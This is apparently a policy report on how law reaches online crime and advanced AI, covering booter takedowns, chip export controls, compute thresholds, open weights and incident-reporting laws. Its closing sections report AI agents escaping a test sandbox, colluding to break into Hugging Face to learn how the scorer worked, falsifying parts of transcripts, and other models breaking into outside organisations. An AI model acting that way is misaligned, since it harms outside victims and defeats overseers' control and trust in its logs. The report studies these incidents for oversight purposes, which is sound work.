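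The 95% figure assumes that every site in the same sales network used the same bank. The researchers bought from a sample of sites, and their purchases confirmed this with two exceptions. More importantly, they had found a promising target but had not tested the effect of attacking it. They proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain kinds of card payment with banks on a list. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases, faster than sellers could find new banks.

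In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods. Brand owners, payment companies and a White House official had also agreed on a quicker way to handle complaints. A brand owner could buy a counterfeit of its own product and send the evidence to the card company, which would identify the seller's bank and threaten the bank with fines unless it dealt with the account. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the banks used by 40 sales networks over two years that included these campaigns.

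Banks that accept risky merchants often hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller whose account was closed could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars and spend weeks finding another bank.

Sales of counterfeit software paid for by card collapsed. Illegal pharmacies suffered less, in campaigns that McCoy and colleagues judged less carefully executed. Some pharmacy networks closed, while others turned to riskier ways of taking payment and completed fewer orders. The researchers observed these campaigns as they unfolded and could not choose at random which sellers the brand owners pursued, so the better result for software may reflect more careful work by its makers or some difference between the two markets. Some customers may also have found counterfeits they could pay for in other ways.

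This kind of enforcement required no arrests. It worked mainly through contracts between card companies and banks, with some encouragement from government, which helps explain its speed. The drawback is that a private company could cut off a seller without a court hearing, which would matter much more if the seller had been wrongly accused.

Google has used a similar approach against people who register accounts in bulk for fraud and spam. Google (2015) says it raised the black-market price of its accounts by 30–40% by attacking the suppliers these people relied on. Price is a useful measure when nobody can count the offences, and it fits Goldsmith's standard that regulation should make an activity more difficult or expensive. But a rise of that size would not deter a buyer who makes far more from each account than it costs.

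### Arrests, seizures and warnings in the attack-for-hire market

In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a computer with so much traffic that it can't respond to its real users. Websites known as booters sell these attacks from a few dollars a month, mostly to people who want to knock opponents out of online games. Many of the attacks work by getting badly configured machines to send large replies to the victim. The University of Cambridge runs decoys that look like such machines. The decoys record each attempted attack and its target without passing the traffic on, so these attacks can be counted more directly than most other crimes.

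In *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) used five years of these records to compare different kinds of police action. They focused on June 2016 to January 2019, when the underlying trend was stable. They used a statistical model to predict weekly attacks from the season and the rising trend, then looked for periods when the actual number fell well below the prediction.

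Arrests had little effect. The researchers identified 45 arrests in five campaigns, and the three campaigns that accounted for 38 of them had no significant effect. Widely reported court cases had no consistent effect either, and longer sentences did not lead to larger falls. Messages in the booters' chat channels suggest this was because users thought the police would not bother with them or could not reach them, with one writing that "the FBI has no control over France."

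The arrest of four people linked to Webstresser, the most popular booter of its time, coincided with a 25% fall in attacks that lasted only two weeks. Smaller booters had resold Webstresser's attack capacity, so its closure disrupted them too. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 144% in the same period, probably in protest against the Dutch police who had made the arrests.

Attacks fell more after law enforcement targeted things that many booters shared. In 2016 American law enforcement warned the administrator of Hackforums, the forum where booters found most of their customers, that he could face legal consequences. He closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell by about 28%. No single marketplace replaced it. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 domain names and arrested three people, and attacks fell by 39% for around two months. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna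 and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly returned under a new name.

In the Cambridge comparison, Collier and colleagues found the drops first and then matched them to police actions, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. They attributed some of the drops that followed court cases to large booters shutting down temporarily for unrelated reasons.

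In a bigger operation in December 2022, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Dutch police seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then working. They seized another 13 domains in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks what happened afterwards, using visits to the seized sites and four separate records of attacks. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank booters beforehand, which gave them a stake in the outcome, though their findings are not very favourable to the operation.

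The first seizures cut attacks by 20–40%, but for no more than about six weeks. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. After the second round, all 11 booters came back, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, yet attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues think new booters may have taken over the customers, or customers may have found other ways to attack.

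Even the six-week fall in attacks may be partly seasonal, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four records showed a significant dip in December 2021, when there was no such operation. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

Booters may also have started moving beyond the reach of law enforcement. American companies had registered 88% of the domain names in the first round but only 69% of the 13 in the second. With so few names, the drop could easily be chance, but if it is a real trend, each operation makes the next one harder.

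The police also tried to reduce demand. Between December 2017 and June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters and warned them that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets, which had been rising, levelled off during the campaign while attacks elsewhere kept growing. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

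That result has not held up well. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries using a stronger design, difference-in-differences. It measured how much attacks changed in a country that ran adverts, then subtracted the change over the same weeks in similar countries that didn't, to cancel out anything that affected all of them. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch ones.

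These results are inconclusive and don't show that adverts fail. In Denmark, the estimate was a fall of 27%, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The records also show where the victims were, while the adverts reached people in the attacker's country. Data from one booter suggest that only about half of the attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that British officers were also visiting young people at home at the time, so the visits, or the visits and adverts together, may explain the success in Britain.

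| Action | Change in attacks | How long it lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three campaigns with 38 arrests | No significant change | No effect to measure | Collier and colleagues |
| Arrests and closure of Webstresser | Down 25% | Two weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Closure of the booter section on Hackforums, 2016 | Down about 28% | A prolonged period | Collier and colleagues |
| 15 domain names seized and three arrests, December 2018 | Down 39% | About two months | Collier and colleagues |
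| 49 domain names seized, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | Six weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| 13 domain names seized, May 2023 | No clear change | No effect to measure | Vu and colleagues |
| British search adverts, 2017–18 | Growth stopped | About six months | Collier and colleagues |
| Seven later advert campaigns, 2021–22 | Five with no significant change, one fall, one rise | Not established | Moneva and Leukfeldt |

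### Why some effects lasted longer than others

Putting pressure on shared infrastructure generally did more than pursuing individuals, but the two are hard to separate. The FBI's 2018 operation combined seizures with arrests. Interviews also suggest that the seizures worked partly through their effect on the people who ran the servers. A small number of server managers supplied attack capacity to much of the market, and one booter operator told Collier and colleagues that 70% of his capacity came from other sites. After the seizures, several managers quit, and one said that such tedious work was no longer worth the risk. So it can be worth pursuing individuals if the rest of the market depends on them and can't easily replace them.

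How hard it was to replace what offenders lost also helps explain how long the effects lasted. The booters that returned after the second round of seizures typically had their sites running again two hours after registering a new domain name. A seller of counterfeit software who lost a bank account faced weeks of work and a large loss, and nobody managed to rebuild the marketplace on Hackforums. A point of control is a company, product or service that an activity depends on and that law can reach. Domain names and bank accounts can both be points of control, but an offender can replace a domain name much faster.

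Even an expensive point of control can lose its value. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and their revenue dropped sharply, but they switched to cryptocurrency. Card payments remained a good target for longer in the counterfeit trade because its customers were ordinary shoppers who wanted to pay by card. Earlier research by some of the *Priceless* team found that one large online pharmacy took more than 95% of its revenue by card.

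If attacks fall by 30% for six weeks and then recover, the operation has prevented only about 3.5% of a year's attacks. To keep attacks 30% lower all year, the police would need eight or nine such operations, each working as well as the first. The failure of the second round in 2023 suggests that repeat operations might not work as well. The seizures may still have some lasting value, because Vu and colleagues found that users had become more worried about arrest and less likely to think that booters were legal.

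The evidence on whether law failed to control the internet therefore varies by offence. Attacks for hire fell and then came back, which supports the claim that law failed. Sales of counterfeit software paid for by card collapsed once brand owners and card companies worked together, which counts against that claim. The GDPR is harder to judge because fines are evidence of what regulators did, not of how companies now behave.

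Arrest rates would not have shown the success against counterfeit software, because the campaign did not depend on arrests. To know whether its enforcement works, an authority has to count the offences themselves, ideally also in a comparable place where nobody took action, and keep counting for much longer than two months. For offences involving AI, it also needs a count that, unlike IC3's complaint figures, doesn't depend on victims noticing the AI.

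## Finding where law can take hold of advanced AI

Enforcement against online crime worked best when it took away something offenders could not quickly replace, such as the bank accounts behind spam. To look for equivalents in advanced AI, a government can follow the supply chain from the machines that make chips to the customer who pays for a chatbot. At each link, it needs to know how many firms operate, where they are, how easily customers could replace them, and what the law could require of them.

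### From chip factories to customers

The supply chain for advanced chips has the fewest suppliers at its start, where only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear soon. Some experts think factories could make high-end chips without these machines, but much less efficiently. Governments can require a licence to sell the machines and another to service those already sold.

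TSMC in Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to a 2023 figure in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A law could require TSMC to check who its customers are, but buyers can conceal their identities by using front companies. The Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips that way.

Chip design is becoming less concentrated. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips most developers use for AI, at over 90%. That figure excludes Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which its partner Broadcom supplies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. (The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers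 use as a unit of computing power.) A rule that covered only Nvidia would now miss many AI chips, but one that covered all the large designers would still apply to just a few companies.

The next link is the data centre. Outside China, a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres that can train large models. Smaller specialists known as neoclouds also buy Nvidia chips and rent them out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that up to 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Law can require cloud companies to identify their customers, report very large jobs and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But a customer refused by one company can try another, so these requirements have to cover nearly all cloud companies.

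Frontier developers are also few, and nearly all are in the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places without frontier developers, including the EU. It found that only 22% of the relevant provisions there were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Most governments therefore must rely on regulating whoever sells or uses a model inside their borders. Customers who need the best model have few alternatives to a frontier developer, but many other suppliers can provide last year's abilities.

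App stores, websites that host model files, and card companies stand between developers and the public. A government can order them to remove an app, delete a file, or refuse a payment. Such orders put pressure on a company that sells access, because it has to collect money. They do little to stop free downloads, because no payment is involved and anyone who has the file can post it elsewhere.

### Why computing power is easier to control than data or ideas

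Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is a better point of control than the data, algorithms and talent that developers also need. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold it, because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy data or a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and engineers can calculate how many operations the chips have performed. Finally, its supply is concentrated in a few firms that can't be replaced quickly.

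A trained model is much harder to control. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models as hard to detect and measure, because a single copy runs on far fewer chips than it took to train. They want rules on development as well as use partly for this reason, and partly because a model can pose risks out of proportion to the scale or sensitivity of the task it is used for.

They acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but may not show whether it is used for AI or ordinary computing. Some specialised models need little compute and could still be dangerous. Monitoring what customers compute could expose private or commercially sensitive information, so they recommend exempting small-scale computing from the rules.

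Growth in chip sales has made the task harder since 2024. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an authority that registers new chips would have to track about six times as much new computing power each quarter after two years. The US government also gave up a source of information in January 2025, when President Trump revoked an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report large computing clusters.

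### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has used its control over chips mainly to limit China's access to computing power. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and it tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports itself.

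As of early December 2026, Washington allows exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, although Nvidia has stopped selling it to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment and require US permission to service restricted machines in China. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the chips they ship abroad.

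The published estimates of smuggling have very wide ranges. They come from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank; Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk; and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares all three.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
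| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Trade records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

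Epoch AI's central estimate would mean that smuggling supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, a serious leak, but the controls have still had some effect. Smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and China remains far behind in computing capacity. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so if they were also a third of China's, China had only about 9% of the world's total.

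Whether that gap lasts depends on how well Chinese chips can replace American ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identified two obstacles: export controls on chip-making equipment, which make mass production more expensive, and unreliable, poorly documented software. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released models that support Huawei's Ascend chips, so the software obstacle seems to be shrinking, at least for running models.

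None of the smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting them was generally legal until November 2026. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, as measured under US export rules. That is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 points each. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

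Enforcing the limit requires knowing who the customers really are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce even its existing policies without a scheme for identifying customers. Nvidia has begun to collect some of this information, reportedly by requiring neoclouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them. A supplier can act faster than a regulator, but Nvidia profits from the sales it is supposed to check.

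### Checking where the chips are

A server at a known location can help detect smuggling by sending a chip a message and timing the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, although someone who copied the chip's secret key could answer from another machine near the server.

CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles at best. Either level of accuracy is enough to tell a data centre in Malaysia from one in Shanghai. But location checks don't show who is using a chip, so they cannot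 catch a company that rents through an intermediary.

The industry has disagreed about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

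Nvidia's later actions make his account more believable. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. The software covers about 100,000 GPUs, probably 1% or less of the AI chips American companies have sold since 2022.

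The Chip Security Act might not lead to timed signals, because the current draft would also allow inspections or statements from the companies themselves. Past inspections have a mixed record. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted. Counting installed chips can reveal more. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's records showed the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, and nobody has proved where the rest went.

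People inside these companies may know more than any tracking system can show. The Senate has passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), but the House had not passed it as of May.

### Compute thresholds and how they erode

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. SB 53 and other US state laws use 10^26. If an H100 chip performs about 4 x 10^14 operations a second in practice, a training run of 10^26 would take roughly 29,000 of them 100 days.

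A compute threshold is easy to apply because developers know before training whether they will cross it. It also spares small companies. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that both companies fall below California's threshold.

The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that first took C operations will take C / r^t after t years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a fall of 2.8-fold a year. Four years contain six such halvings:

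10^26 / 2^6 = 10^26 / 64 ≈ 1.6 x 10^24

A model with that ability would then fall well below both thresholds. A developer could train it in 100 days on about 450 H100s, fewer than a Chinese company can now rent abroad without a US licence.

The rate is quite uncertain. The researchers estimated a halving time of 5 to 14 months, which puts the four-year figure between 1.3 x 10^23 and 9 x 10^24. They also measured how well models released up to 2023 predicted text, so the rate may be different for newer abilities, such as carrying out long software projects, which depend heavily on later stages of training.

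The cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score is a separate measure, because it also falls when chips get cheaper, companies cut their prices or a smaller model matches a larger one. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, putting 13 into the formula would give 3.5 x 10^21 operations after four years, more than 400 times too low on the central estimate. The rate at which cost falls is useful for judging how soon many people will be able to afford an ability that some model already has.

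A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As computing gets cheaper, companies far from the frontier will cross 10^25, and regulators will have to supervise more models, many of them unremarkable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) recommends using compute only as a first filter and giving more weight to tests for dangerous abilities. That is sensible, but it is much less simple than a fixed threshold, because a developer can't run those tests until it has a model to test.

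### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, someone who wants its abilities doesn't need to train one. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. The availability of open-weight models matters more for control than the slow erosion of thresholds. If the lag is six months, an ability that only a few supervised companies have now could be available to anyone by summer 2027.

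A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that a host has over its users. Its safety tests also become less informative, as Toh and Jain point out, because users can alter the model after it passes. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. A regulator should assume that someone will remove the refusals from any popular open-weight model, although that experiment used a 2023 model and removing safeguards doesn't give a model knowledge it never had.

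The case for openness is also strong. People can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to a company, adapt it to languages that large developers neglect, and examine it independently. Openness makes everyone less dependent on a few American and Chinese firms. In 2024 a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act if the evidence changed.

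Closed models are not entirely secure either. Sastry and colleagues warn that thieves can steal the weights, and researchers have removed safeguards from a closed model through the developer's customisation service. In the second case, however, the developer could detect the attack and close the account.

The disagreement depends on how much harm a model could do without its safeguards, and whether anyone could undo it. The benefits of openness probably outweigh the harm for a model that writes better spam, but a single release could do enough harm to outweigh them if the model substantially helps someone make a pathogen. Toh and Jain accept open weights for less capable models and oppose them for frontier models. But it is hard to know whether a model is too dangerous to release openly before its release, when the decision can still be reversed but there is the least evidence to base it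 on.

Law can do the most before a developer publishes a model's weights. It can require the developer to test a version with the safeguards removed, since some users will have that version, and to withhold the weights if the results are bad enough. American or European law has much less influence over a developer in China that doesn't do business in the US or Europe.

Some control over large-scale use remains after a developer publishes a model's weights. Sastry and colleagues expected the most powerful models to need closely connected data-centre chips. A company that serves an open-weight model to thousands of customers therefore needs a data centre, and a regulator can treat it much like any other provider. Sites that host model files can delete dangerous versions, which makes those versions harder to find. Fraud law also applies whichever model the offender used. But developers can often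 compress a large model until it runs on cheaper hardware, and authorities may not notice someone running such a copy at home until that person has caused harm.

### Which activities have a point of control

| Activity | Whom law can reach | Strength of control |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | The developer, its cloud company and chip suppliers | Strong, mainly for the United States and China |
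| Selling access to a hosted model | The developer, app stores and card companies | Strong where the developer has staff, assets or paying customers |
| Building large data centres despite export controls | Makers of chips and chip-making equipment | Partial, since smuggling is extensive |
| Renting large amounts of compute abroad | Cloud companies and their chip suppliers | Partial and largely untested |
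| Publishing a model's weights | The developer, before release | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| Serving an open-weight model to many customers | The hosting company | Partial, since customers can move to another host |
| Altering or running a copy privately | Only the user, usually after harm | Almost none |
| Training a small, specialised dangerous model | The developer, if anyone knows about it | Almost none |

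A dangerous ability can move down this table within a few years, or within months if a developer publishes the weights. An authority can act before then only if it knows the ability exists.

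## Getting regulators the facts in time

Most of what regulators know about a frontier developer comes from the developer. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see the experiments, internal tools and near misses behind it. Recent laws try to bring out this information by making developers publish safety plans, report incidents, answer questions and open their models to inspection, and by protecting employees who report concerns. Regulators learned rather little through these channels during several incidents in 2026.

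### What developers must disclose, and how quickly

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to avoid misleading statements about whether they do, so outsiders can check a developer's conduct against its framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company appeared to have released such a model without them, according to Fortune (2026). Whether or not the allegation is right, it relied on the published framework. But an analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a developer can protect itself by promising little.

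An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026). New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay." The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment (TNW, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

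The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. Under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so one that takes three months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can also demand the documents that providers must keep, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The Commission sets the deadline in each request and can fine a provider for an incorrect or incomplete answer.

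The European Commission sent AI companies its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the duties of general-purpose AI providers. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. A Commission spokesman quoted in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) said they mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks.

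The European Commission did not name the recipients, and nothing public shows what they answered. A request is a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation. The Commission has said its "first tool of choice" is still technical dialogue with providers, so much of what it learns may never become public.

Article 92 goes further and lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each decision sets its own deadline.

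Before August, the European Commission needed a company's consent to access its AI models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic faced pressure to provide its Claude Mythos model. The Commission can now require access, but the evaluation unit had only 36 people when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

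The remaining channels depend on people choosing to report what they know. The EU has a complaint form for the public, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects certain employees who report risks, but legislators dropped contractors from that protection when they narrowed the bill. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act as of January 2026.

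### Who told whom about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Agents built on those models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

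| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in and says it has told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it |
| 29 July | METR's investigators start work at OpenAI |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that the incident fell below the reporting threshold |
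| 24 August | The European Commission sends its first information requests |
| 26 August | METR publishes its findings |

Hugging Face, the victim, made the first public disclosure in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI publicly identified the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the activity. But by the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had already stopped it and begun to reconstruct what happened, according to OpenAI (2026).

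It is less clear what governments knew. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Commission's spokesman said only that it keeps in close contact with the companies. Outsiders can't check Benifei's complaint without the date of OpenAI's first message to Brussels. The Commission could not yet have compelled an answer in July.

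### What METR could and could not find out

OpenAI invited METR to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. They ended up with around 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

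This was far more than any state would have received through an incident report. California's law and similar laws in New York and Illinois require little more than the date and a brief summary (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

But OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. It limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity in May. METR also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says this took out nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with developers and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

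The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains almost no evidence of whether OpenAI's managers acted properly. Only an authority with legal powers can get evidence of managers' conduct from an unwilling company. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the state sued OpenAI in November.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an investigator can't assume that a developer's logs are accurate, even if the developer shares them in good faith. METR has since said that a full inquiry would need to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

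### Why no American law clearly required a report

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in meets it. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

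The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, which had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. The increased risk of catastrophe is hardest to establish, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must judge whether an incident reveals greater danger before reporting it is required, when the purpose of reporting is to find that out. The Office of Emergency Services replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That concern is fair, since a small office could be overwhelmed by trivial notices. But a report with only a date and a summary takes little time to write or read, so the threshold for requiring one can be low. The authority can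 then ask for a fuller account of the few incidents that matter.

A list of events that always require notice would also help. Under international health rules, countries must report even a single case of smallpox or a new type of human influenza. A similar list for AI could include any case of a model entering another organisation's systems without authorisation.

Faster deadlines would not have solved this problem. Even if SB 53 had covered the break-in and OpenAI had discovered it the day it began, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 26 July, five days after OpenAI went public.

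### Break-ins that Anthropic found months later

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. According to PBS, Anthropic had given the models a hacking exercise with a fictional scenario, and it said it had contacted the organisations but did not name them. The earliest break-in happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement.

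SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, Mission Local reports. Even if it had, the 15 days would have begun only when Anthropic found the incidents. A duty to tell the affected organisation promptly, whatever the level of harm, would help in such cases, because an organisation can't check what an intruder reached if it doesn't know about the break-in. But it would not help until the developer looked for incidents in its own records.

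### Models that never leave the company

The most capable model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Developers often use such models before anyone else can, with fewer safeguards and more access to company systems. Outsiders can learn about a released model from complaints, news reports and independent tests, but they usually have none of these for an internal one.

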